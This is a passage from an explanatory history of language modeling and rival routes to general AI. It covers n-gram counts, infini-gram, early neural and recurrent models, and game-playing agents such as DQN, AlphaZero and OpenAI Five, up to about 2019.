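The web models were thousands of times larger than Goodman's, but they still did the same job of ranking candidates. One reason is that longer sequences seldom recur, even in a trillion words. The counts from Buck and colleagues' English corpus show how quickly the evidence thins out. The last column divides the 975 billion tokens by the number of different sequences:

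| Sequence length | Different sequences (billions) | Average occurrences of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 370 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 64 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 16 |
| 4 | 156.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 263.7 | 4 |

Stock phrases push these averages up, so the typical five-word sequence must have occurred only once or twice.

N-gram models depend heavily on the amount of training text because they can't apply what they learn from one phrase to a similar one. The Arabic system put "controversial" in the wrong place because the phrase "controversial press statements" never appeared in its language model's training data, 630 million tokens of mostly news text. That text must have contained a huge number of other adjectives in front of nouns, but the model couldn't use them as evidence about this adjective and these nouns.

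An obvious remedy is to add a second n-gram model that predicts parts of speech, so that all adjectives share their counts. Monz found that this raised BLEU by only 0.07 points over four Arabic test sets, because part-of-speech sequences are so general that they barely distinguish one candidate translation from another. Monz did better with about 150,000 small models, which added 1.25 points on one of the news test sets. Each model covered one word used as one part of speech and predicted the parts of speech around it. The gain shows that generalizing across similar words was useful, but Monz had to decide in advance which words should count as similar, and in what respect.

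The model also uses only the last few words to predict the next one. Suppose a text reads "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? The answer is". A five-gram model that counts the question mark as a token predicts from "? The answer is" alone, so it makes the same prediction whatever the question was. More training text cannot help, because the question is not part of the model's input. This rules out most of what a general system has to do, such as following an instruction given a sentence earlier.

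### N-grams of any length

The five-word limit was partly due to storage, and later researchers removed it. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens so that a program can count a sequence of any length. Their index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "party on" are therefore next to each other, and the program only has to find the first and the last to count them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs 10 terabytes of disk space, while a table of five-gram counts alone would need 28 terabytes.

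The "∞-gram" model predicts the next token by finding the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the corpus and counting which tokens follow it there. This is close to what Halevy and colleagues had recommended, since the model keeps all the data rather than summarizing it.

Using a corpus of 360 billion tokens, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a five-gram model of the same corpus. Liu and colleagues had first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Accuracy was above 75% when at least 15 tokens of context matched the corpus, but such long matches were uncommon. Although the model had no limit on context length, the longest match it could find was six tokens (often only four or five words) or fewer in half of all cases.

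The ∞-gram model was good at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names that had already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. Liu and colleagues attributed this to too little context. The model makes the problem worse by always discarding the earliest words first when it shortens its context. In the question about Darwin's book, it would drop "Who wrote" before "The answer is", although the answer depends on the question.

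Mixing the ∞-gram model's predictions with those of a neural model still lowered perplexity considerably. For the smallest GPT-2, perplexity fell from 22.9 to 13.6. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it fell from 4.65 to 3.95 when the ∞-gram model could search 1.8 trillion tokens, a reduction of 0.24 bits per token. So even a large network had not learned everything that literal matching can find in a corpus of that size.

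The lower perplexity did not lead to better generated text. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that the ∞-gram model sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens, which led the combined model off the subject, and they concluded that it was not ready to replace neural models. A few such tokens have little effect on average perplexity over human-written text, because each prediction starts from the correct preceding words. But when a model generates text, each mistake becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

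## Neural and recurrent language models, 2000 to 2016

An n-gram model can't apply what it learns about "cat" to "dog". In 2000, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, by Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent at the Université de Montréal, described a neural network that could learn which words are alike while it learned to predict text. In their example, a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also assign a high probability to "A dog was running in a room", because each word has a similar role to its counterpart in the first sentence. A longer paper with the same title, by Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), became the standard reference.

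### Words as vectors

Like an n-gram model, the network predicts the next word from a fixed number of earlier words. It begins by looking up each of them in a table that holds a vector for every word in the vocabulary, here a list of 30 to 100 numbers. It joins these lists into one long list $x$. A hidden layer then computes weighted sums of the numbers in $x$ and squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh. Finally, the output layer gives every word $i$ in the vocabulary a score $y_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

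$$y=b+Wx+U\tanh(d+Hx),\qquad P(i\mid \text{context})=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The weights $b$, $W$, $U$, $d$ and $H$ and all the word vectors are parameters. After each word of the training text, the training program changes them slightly to make the word that came next more probable.

A toy version shows how training on one word also changes the predictions for similar words. It has one word of context, a vector of two numbers for each word, no hidden layer and three possible next words: "sleeps", "morning" and "of". Suppose "cat" and "dog" already have similar vectors and the output weights are all zero, so each next word has a probability of 1/3. One training step on "cat sleeps", with a step size of 1, adds two thirds of the vector for "cat" to the weights for "sleeps" and subtracts one third of it from the weights for each of the other two words.

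| Word before | Vector | P("sleeps") before | P("sleeps") after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1.0, 0.2) | 33% | 59% |
| dog | (0.9, 0.3) | 33% | 57% |
| Tuesday | (−0.8, 0.5) | 33% | 20% |

The phrase "dog sleeps" never appeared in the training data, but the network now gives it almost as high a probability as "cat sleeps". In the real network, training also adjusts the vectors. Words that come before the same kinds of words get similar adjustments, so the vectors for "cat" and "dog" end up close together without anyone labeling the words as animals.

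The network had to learn its word vectors by prediction to do much better than a smoothed trigram model, which had a perplexity of 348. When Bengio and colleagues calculated the vectors beforehand from counts of neighboring words and kept them fixed, the network's perplexity was 345.8. Training the vectors together with the other weights reduced it to 265.

### A tie at far greater cost

The best system in the paper from 2000 mixed the network's predictions with those of the trigram model and reached a perplexity of 258 on the Brown Corpus, after training on 800,000 words. Goodman obtained the same data and tested how well n-gram models could do on it:

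| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Trigram with older smoothing, the original baseline | 348 |
| Trigram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 316 |
| Four-gram with word clusters | 271 |
| Best neural network, mixed with the original trigram | 258 |
| Elaborate mixture of n-grams over words and clusters | 254.6 |

Better smoothing alone closed more than a third of the gap between the original baseline and the network. Goodman called the mixture's small lead over the network meaningless. He also pointed out that the network relied on the weak trigram model for rare words and would probably improve with a better one. Although he was pessimistic about language modeling, he thought the neural results were very good.

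But the network needed far more computation than an n-gram model. An n-gram model can look up the probability of a word, while the network has to score every word in the vocabulary to get one probability. With a vocabulary of about 18,000 words, this took more than 10 million arithmetic operations per word of training text, 99.7% of them in the output layer. Bengio and colleagues needed about three weeks on 40 processors to make five passes through 14 million words of Associated Press news.

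The network's advantage was also smaller on this larger corpus. Its perplexity was 109, against 117 for the best n-gram model, while on the Brown Corpus the figures were 252 and 312. The gain from Goodman's combination of techniques had shrunk as the training text grew, and a skeptic could see the same pattern here. But the network showed no sign of overfitting after five passes, so it might have improved with more training.

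Engineers found ways to use such networks with less computation. In *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Schwenk and Koehn used a neural model to predict only the 8,000 most common words of a 273,000-word vocabulary and left the rest to an n-gram model. They used the neural model only to reorder up to 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence, because running it during the search would have taken too long. Even with these limits, it did the same job better than the n-gram model it supplemented, raising the BLEU score for Arabic to English by more than two points.

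### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The Montréal network still saw only a few words at a time. A recurrent network reads one word or character after another and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from each step to the next:

$$h_t=\tanh(W_{xh}\,x_t+W_{hh}\,h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input and $h_{t-1}$ the previous state. The network predicts the next item from $h_t$. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) illustrates this with the word "hello". The network should predict another "l" after the first "l", and "o" after the second. The current letter is the same both times, so only the state distinguishes the two cases. In principle, the state could also carry a question from the beginning of a paragraph to the place where its answer belongs, which no five-gram model can do.

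Recurrent networks were hard to train. To learn that an early word matters for a later prediction, the training program has to pass the error in that prediction back through every step in between, and each step multiplies this error signal by some factor. A factor of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of the signal after 50 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow 117-fold, which disrupts learning. According to *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011), researchers almost abandoned recurrent networks because of proofs of this problem in the early 1990s and failures in practice.

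Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It adds memory cells that can hold a value over many steps:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The cell's new content $c_t$ is a mixture of its old content and a candidate value $g_t$, which the network computes from the current input and the previous state. The network also computes the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ at each step. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that control, respectively, how much of the old content to keep, how much of the candidate value to add and how much of the cell's content to output. A cell could, for example, store a 1 at an opening quotation mark and keep it until the closing mark, with $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0. When $f_t$ is near 1, the error signal also hardly shrinks as it passes back through the cell.

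### Fewer errors from less text

The first recurrent model to make a strong impression in speech recognition was not an LSTM. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, used the simple kind, with a few hundred numbers in its state, and passed the error back only one step. They mixed its predictions with those of a five-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing and let the mixture reorder a recognizer's candidate transcripts of *Wall Street Journal* sentences:

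| Training words | Perplexity, five-gram alone | Perplexity, with network | Word errors, five-gram alone | Word errors, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 336 | 271 | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 million | 287 | 225 | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| 6.4 million | 221 | 156 | 13.5% | 11.7% |

With more text, the network's cut in perplexity grew from 19% to 29%, the opposite of what the Associated Press experiment had suggested. The network in the last row was also larger, with 250 hidden units instead of 90, because Mikolov and colleagues thought that more text needed a larger hidden layer. Combining the five-gram model with three networks that kept learning as they processed the test text lowered perplexity to 121 and the word error rate to 11.1%, with 18% fewer errors than the five-gram model alone. Goodman's best combination had cut perplexity by nearly as much but errors by only 8.9%.

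The recognizer in this test was far from the best available, and weak systems are easier to improve. Mikolov and colleagues therefore also tried a state-of-the-art recognizer for meetings. Its n-gram model, trained on more than 1.3 billion words, gave an error rate of 24.1%. A recurrent network trained on only 5.4 million words reached 23.7% by itself, and three networks combined with the large n-gram model reached 22.8%. The small corpus was part of the reason, since it consisted of meeting transcripts and telephone conversations much like the test data. But a five-gram model trained on the same 5.4 million words reached only 25.7%, so the network clearly learned more from them.

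Mikolov and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the "myth" that language modeling is just counting n-grams and that only more data can improve it. Training time was still an obstacle, since their most complex models took several weeks to train on 6.4 million words. Google had by then counted n-grams in two trillion words.

### Generated text

Researchers also began to judge these models by the text they produced. Sutskever and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 4.9 million parameters to predict single characters. They trained it on about 100 megabytes of text for five days, using eight graphics processors. In this network, the current character selects the weights that update the state. The network needed 1.60 bits per character on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.66 for the best comparable character model and 1.51 for a compression program that also used whole words.

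The samples had few misspelled words and a good deal of correct grammar but made no sense, as in the phrase "consistent street forests" from 2011. The sample containing that phrase was also the most intriguing of up to ten. More controlled tests showed that the network could do something exact matching could not. It had never seen the made-up citation "ABC et al", but it continued the string with a year and a closing bracket if there was an opening bracket before it, and otherwise put the year in its own brackets. In another test, Sutskever and colleagues shuffled seven consecutive words from *Anna Karenina* and had the network score all 5,040 orders. It ranked the original order highest for 34% of the passages, compared with 27% for the older character model.

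Training the same network on ten times as much Wikipedia text improved its result only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits. Sutskever and colleagues took this to mean that 100 megabytes of text was enough for a network of that size. They suggested that "brute force alone" might do much better if someone could train networks with billions of connections.

In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) explained why memory matters for generation. A model that sees only its last few outputs has little chance of recovering from a mistake, because the mistake soon makes up most of its context. A model with a longer memory can use the earlier text to recover. Graves trained an LSTM with seven layers and about 21 million weights on raw Wikipedia pages, including their formatting codes and foreign scripts, and let it carry information across as many as 10,000 characters. On a small newspaper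 corpus, LSTMs that kept learning during the test had a perplexity of 122 when predicting characters and 117 when predicting whole words, so the character-level network did nearly as well even though it also had to learn spelling.

Karpathy's 2015 blog post went viral, as Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, and brought such experiments to a much wider audience. After a few hours of training on Shakespeare's works, an LSTM wrote scenes with speakers' names and lines such as "Well, your wit is in the care of side and that." Another, with about 10 million parameters, learned from 474 megabytes of Linux source code. It indented its code and closed its brackets correctly, but used variables it had never defined and once tested whether a variable was equal to itself. A third network, trained on a mathematics textbook, opened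 a proof but closed it as a lemma.

Karpathy also examined individual cells in the networks and found that about 5% had an obvious function. One switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Nobody had programmed the cell to do this. It developed during training because keeping track of quotation marks makes the next character easier to predict.

The linguist and computer scientist Yoav Goldberg thought most readers were impressed for the wrong reasons. His reply, *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, used about 30 lines of code to count which character follows each string of a given length, without smoothing. With four characters of context, the output already looked like English. With seven to ten, Goldberg judged the imitation Shakespeare about as good as Karpathy's. A string of ten characters often occurs only once in a corpus of that size, so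 the program must copy many stretches of the original, though a reader who enjoys the result would hardly notice.

On the Linux code, however, the counting program couldn't get brackets and indentation right even with 20 characters of context, because the bracket it needed to close was often further back. Goldberg could have added a bracket counter by hand, but the LSTM had learned to track brackets without one. He found this impressive, provided that Karpathy hadn't picked unusually good samples. The exchange showed that fluent text is weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond local statistics, and that a better test is whether it gets something right that depends on distant text.

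### A billion words

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), by Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, introduced a corpus large enough to test whether neural models could compete with n-grams on large datasets, where n-grams were strongest. The corpus had about 0.8 billion words and a vocabulary of nearly 800,000. A five-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing and 1.76 billion parameters had a perplexity of 67.6. The best recurrent model reached 51.3, and a weighted mixture of all the models reached 43.8. Training the recurrent model took 240 hours on 24 processors, about 19 times as much processor time as training the five-gram model.

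The recurrent network ran alongside a second model that used sequences of up to nine words. Together they had 20 billion parameters, most of which can't have belonged to the network, because the total was the same whether it had 256, 512 or 1,024 hidden units. Perplexity still fell from 58.3 to 54.5 to 51.3 as the network grew.

Three years later, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lowered the best single-model perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0. Its LSTM had about 1 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as the previous best model. Averaging several models lowered perplexity further, to 23.7. In a smaller experiment on the same benchmark, reported in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), doubling the width of a four-layer network lowered its perplexity by 22.5 points, and the researchers expected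 bigger networks to do better still.

The table shows the main comparisons of the period, converted to bits per word. The texts and vocabularies differ between rows, so figures should be compared only within a row. The neural models in the first four rows partly rely on n-grams.

| Test | Training words | Best n-gram model tested | Neural model | Bits saved per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus, 2003 | 0.8 million | 312 | 252 | 0.31 |
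| Associated Press, 2003 | 14 million | 117 | 109 | 0.10 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 2010 | 6.4 million | 221 | 152 | 0.54 |
| Billion words, 2013 | 0.8 billion | 67.6 | 51.3 | 0.40 |
| Billion words, 2016 | 0.8 billion | 67.6 | 30.0 | 1.17 |

The saving in the first row would be close to zero if measured against Goodman's elaborate mixture. By 2016, a single network saved more than a bit per word against a well-smoothed five-gram model, on a corpus about a thousand times larger. Goodman had saved one bit only by combining every available technique and comparing the result with a weaker baseline on a tiny corpus.

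### What the models could not do in 2016

The billion-word benchmark was seriously limited as a test of understanding because its sentences were in random order, so a model could not improve its score by connecting one sentence with another. In 2016, Denis Paperno and colleagues published LAMBADA, a test of this ability. Each item is a passage from a novel with its last word missing. People could guess the word after reading the whole passage, but not from the last sentence alone. In an invented example, a boy rides his sister's bicycle into a canal, the two argue for several sentences, and the passage ends with "I'll buy you a new". The answer is "bicycle", but the final sentence would fit almost any object.

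None of the standard language models in the test, including an LSTM, got more than 1% of the items right. Choosing a random capitalized word from the passage scored about 7%, because the answer was often a character's name. The models thus failed even to favor words already in the passage. However, Paperno and colleagues had deliberately made the test hard for such models by discarding passages whose last word some standard language models could easily predict, so similar models were bound to score badly on the rest. The near-zero scores showed that these models could not yet use the wider story, but did not measure how far they were from doing so.

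By then there was some good evidence that language models could be more than a component of other systems. The same kind of network, given no rules of English, had learned to spell, balance brackets and write plausible code from the text it was trained on, and larger networks kept predicting better. Sutskever and colleagues also took up the argument from text compression that, beyond a certain point, a model can predict better only by understanding the text. In *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, a 2012 talk at Google, Mikolov called language modeling "an artificial intelligence problem".

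The direct evidence favored the case against language modeling as a route to general AI. The measured practical benefits came from ranking transcripts and translations that other systems had proposed, and the text the models generated made sense for only a phrase or two. Karpathy, who was enthusiastic about recurrent networks, warned that they memorize sequences extremely well but don't always generalize in the right way. He also noted that doubling the size of a network's state, which serves as its memory, quadruples the computation at each step. He saw more promise in attention, which lets a network access stored information directly.

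The evidence was therefore reason to expect that larger networks would have lower perplexity, but not yet that they would answer questions or follow instructions. Researchers were only starting to test whether a network trained to predict text could be reused for other tasks. The record perplexity of 30.0 did not show that it could, because a network can reach that score without relating one sentence to the next.

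## Other routes to general AI that were favored from 2012 to 2019

While recurrent networks were setting records for perplexity, the largest projects aimed at general AI mostly pursued other approaches, such as training agents to play games or simulating brains. At the time, their results were more impressive than those of text prediction. Developers later used some of these projects' methods to train language models.

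### What researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people, including participants in conferences on general AI and 100 of the most cited AI researchers, and 170 replied. Asked which approaches might contribute most, respondents could choose any number of 17 answers:

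| Approach | Share | Approach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Another method, known to someone | 23.7% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
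| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Robotics | 4.1% |
| Another method, still unknown | 32.5% | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | | |

Müller and Bostrom, not the respondents, chose the poll's options, which didn't include language. They called the list eclectic and attached little significance to the particular options, which were there partly to get people thinking before they guessed at dates. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets were each chosen by more than a third of respondents, so the main ingredients of later language models were already popular. The poll doesn't show how many people expected next-word prediction to combine them.

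OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals in June, six months after its founding. The goals were to measure how well an agent achieves its user's aims in many environments, build a robot that does housework, build an agent that understands language, and build a single agent that plays many games. OpenAI included language mainly as a way to give an agent instructions. It saw promising algorithms for question answering, parsing and translation, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. It expected to develop new learning algorithms for those tasks.

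*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 active projects and found little change in the field since 2017. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The survey sorted projects by traits such as size, country and stated goals, so it can't show how many were trying to reach general AI through text.

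### Atari, chess and Go

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes it favor those that lead to more reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined this method with a deep neural network at DeepMind, a London AI company. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, received the last four screen images of an Atari video game and estimated how much future reward each possible action would bring. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, gets reward $r$ and ends up in situation $s'$. Training then moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward

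$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the network values a move at 2, the move earns 1 point and the best next move is worth 3, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, and training raises the estimate. Over many such steps, credit for a point spreads back to the moves that made it possible.

DQN beat earlier methods on six of the first seven games and a human expert on three. Two years later, Kumaran and Hassabis reported in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that it beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and performed at over 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of the 49. It used the same settings for every game and started with no knowledge of any of them. Kumaran and Hassabis called this the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent that could be trained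 from raw pixels to actions, and imagined asking such a system to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

Some of DQN's advantage came from being compared with weak baselines, as with the first neural language model. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) identified the assumptions about screen images built into DQN's network and added them to a simple linear model, which performed competitively with DQN.

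A more serious problem was sparse reward. DQN explored by sometimes pressing buttons at random, which works if points are easy to get. But if the first point requires one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four choices at each, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts. Rewards are very rare in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two of the hardest Atari games. To get around this, Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started the agent from game states that human players had reached. This helped substantially, but it required people who could play the game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), success across 57 Atari games came in 2020, with a system that used an extra controller to manage learning in the different games.

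AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that defeated a world champion at Go in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero needed only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that looks at a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. A search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations and produces better move probabilities, $\pi_a$. The program plays both sides of a game this way. Training then reduces

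$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also penalizes large weights.) The second term is a cross-entropy, like a language model's loss, except that the network learns to predict the moves its own search prefers and not the words a person wrote. A better network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from.

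In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized chips generating its practice games. The learning method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the network that played chess couldn't play Go. The method also requires an unambiguous result and exact rules that let the program simulate moves.

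### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, is more like real life because players see only part of the map and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions per game and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Most of its 159 million parameters were in an LSTM, the type of network used in the best language models of 2016. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, mostly by playing against itself.

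OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents quit early in more than 40% of those wins, but it still won 99.0% of the remaining games.

If winning had been the only reward, the agent would have had to learn from one result which of 20,000 decisions mattered. OpenAI therefore gave it points for things that good players value, such as collecting gold and staying alive. At the start of a game, 1,000 units of gold were worth 6 points to a character, compared with 5 for winning. In a small test that rewarded only the final result, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though much more slowly. Basic competence therefore didn't require the detailed rewards, but the champion system relied on people who knew the game well enough to choose them.

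OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters and relied on hand-written rules to buy equipment. Engineers preserved its skill through updates to the game by adapting the existing network about every two weeks and continuing to train it. However, a second agent trained only on the final version used a fifth of the computation and won more than 98% of its games against the first, which had spent months training on earlier versions.

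Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any two-team contest that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Such contests include many games but very little office work, which usually has neither a simulator nor a score.

### A thousand environments

OpenAI saw the problem of narrow skills early. *Universe* (2016), which announced a training platform of that name, pointed out that AlphaGo can easily beat you at Go but can't learn another board game from your explanation. Researchers usually started each agent from scratch and let it act at random through tens of millions of trials. OpenAI proposed training an agent on enough different tasks that it might acquire knowledge and strategies it could reuse on a new one.

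Universe offered about a thousand environments, including web games and browser tasks. In all of them, the agent saw the pixels on a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could practice anything a person does on a computer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the resulting algorithm could be applied to robotics and natural language processing. DeepMind took a similar view and released a simulated 3D world that same week. In *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (2016), Beattie, Leibo and colleagues called for increasingly complex environments for training general agents.

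Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, thought this changed what AI companies would compete over. Clark (2016) argued in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that environments and computation now mattered more than static datasets. He was right about computation, but the next big advance in general capability came from a static dataset, web text.

The early results were mixed. An agent learned a fast version of the table-tennis game *Pong* in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. But only 100 of the 1,000 web games in the first release came with a reward function, because OpenAI needed a separate neural network to read the score off the screen. In some browser tasks, the agents couldn't find the reward by exploring and had to learn by copying people. In none of the successes in the announcement did an agent carry a skill from one environment to another, and OpenAI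 had not yet released a test for this.

### Language and robots

Another idea was to have agents learn language by using it. Mikolov, whose recurrent networks had greatly advanced language modeling, moved to Facebook. In 2015, he, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni proposed that a machine should learn by exchanging messages with a teacher who rewards it for completing tasks. Facebook's CommAI platform grew out of this work. In 2017, Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent in a simulated 3D room to fetch the object named in a short instruction.

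This approach answers an obvious objection to text prediction, that a model can learn how people use the word "pencil" without ever connecting it to a pencil. Its weakness is that someone has to build the world the words refer to. A programmer can put a pencil in a simulated room fairly easily, but including a mortgage or a broken promise would require simulating a good part of society. A huge amount of text about both was already available.

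Robots can learn in the real world, so nobody has to build a simulated one for them, but real time can't be sped up. Ten million trials at ten seconds each would take one robot more than three years. In *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?*, LeCun argued that the reinforcement learning used in most game-playing systems needed too many trials to be practical outside simulations. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation instead, and in 2019 the hand could turn the faces of a real Rubik's Cube. This showed impressive dexterity, but it was far from the housework that OpenAI had set as a goal. General-purpose language models have since learned to control robots.

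### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who headed AI research at Facebook, thought that reward could supply only a small part of what a machine has to learn. In a 2016 talk, he compared intelligence to a cake (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. Supervised learning, which uses labeled examples, was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. LeCun (2019) renamed the main part self-supervised learning, in which a machine predicts one part of its input from another.

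The argument depends on how much information each kind of training provides. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated a few bits for some trials in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per labeled example, and millions of bits for predicting video. He quoted the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who reasoned that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so a person would have to learn from about 10⁵ pieces of information per second, a rate that only the senses provide. Chomsky had used similar arithmetic to argue that a child couldn't learn a billion parameters.

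Next-word prediction fits LeCun's description of self-supervised learning exactly. He gave filling in missing words as an example of common sense, and the abstract of his 2016 NIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, lists text alongside images and video as material to learn from. But by his measure, text provided little information. Picking one token out of 50,000 conveys at most 15.6 bits, while a few frames of video convey millions.

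Video turned out to be much harder to predict. If a ball on a ridge could roll either way, a network that minimizes its average error in each pixel will predict a faint ball on both sides, an outcome that never happens. In his slides, LeCun described the results as blurry. He hoped to fix this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first learns to avoid blur. His group used them to predict short stretches of video, but LeCun said they were still far from a complete solution.

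A language model avoids this problem because it gives every token in its vocabulary a separate probability. After "the ball rolled to the", it can assign 50% each to "left" and "right" without blending them. LeCun also warned that the millions of bits in video were unreliable. Many of them presumably describe details such as the exact texture of grass, whereas writers leave out most details that don't matter.

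### Brains, minds and symbols

The most popular answers in Müller and Bostrom's poll involved studying the mind or the brain. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and a founder of DeepMind, argued in 2017 with three colleagues that neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and show that existing ones were on the right track. DQN seemed to be an example. It stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, which Kumaran and Hassabis compared to the way the hippocampus replays recent events during sleep. Without this replay, DQN's performance fell sharply.

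But Mnih and colleagues also used replay for an ordinary statistical reason. Successive screen images are nearly identical, and a network learns poorly from a long run of similar examples. The likeness to the brain is therefore weak evidence that DQN was on the way to general intelligence.

Cognitive scientists objected that people learn much faster than such systems. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, proposed that machines should build causal models of the world, starting from an intuitive grasp of physics and of people's minds. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly argued for combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) gives the example of a "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can use the word as soon as they hear the definition,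 while the networks of the time needed thousands of examples or more.

Marcus also thought that people read too much into game scores. DeepMind's system had learned to dig a tunnel through the wall in *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor to that system on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they moved the paddle up or down, or added a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that the system had learned what to do in particular situations and had no concept of a wall.

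Networks that worked with text did no better by this standard. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages. The systems' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when the researchers inserted a distracting sentence.

Vicarious's alternative represented objects and their relations explicitly, and it could handle several of the changes to *Breakout*. But Marcus acknowledged that it apparently couldn't learn many different games, as DQN could. Built-in structure helped a program adapt within one game but took away the generality that had made DQN interesting.

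### Why text looked like the weaker bet

In 2016, researchers had good reasons to prefer games to language modeling as a route to general AI. Anyone could understand a victory over a world champion, but even specialists couldn't say what a fall in perplexity from 51 to 30 meant for general ability. AlphaZero soon surpassed the best chess programs without training on human games, while language models imitated human writing and became incoherent after a phrase or two. Agents also perceived and acted, as animals do, and a general AI would presumably have to do both.

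However, games gave clear scores because each had a fixed goal and could be simulated exactly with little computation. A higher score was good evidence that an agent had improved at that game, but poor evidence about other tasks. DQN and AlphaZero showed that one learning method could produce many specialists, but not that it could produce a single system able to do many things.

### "A misstep"

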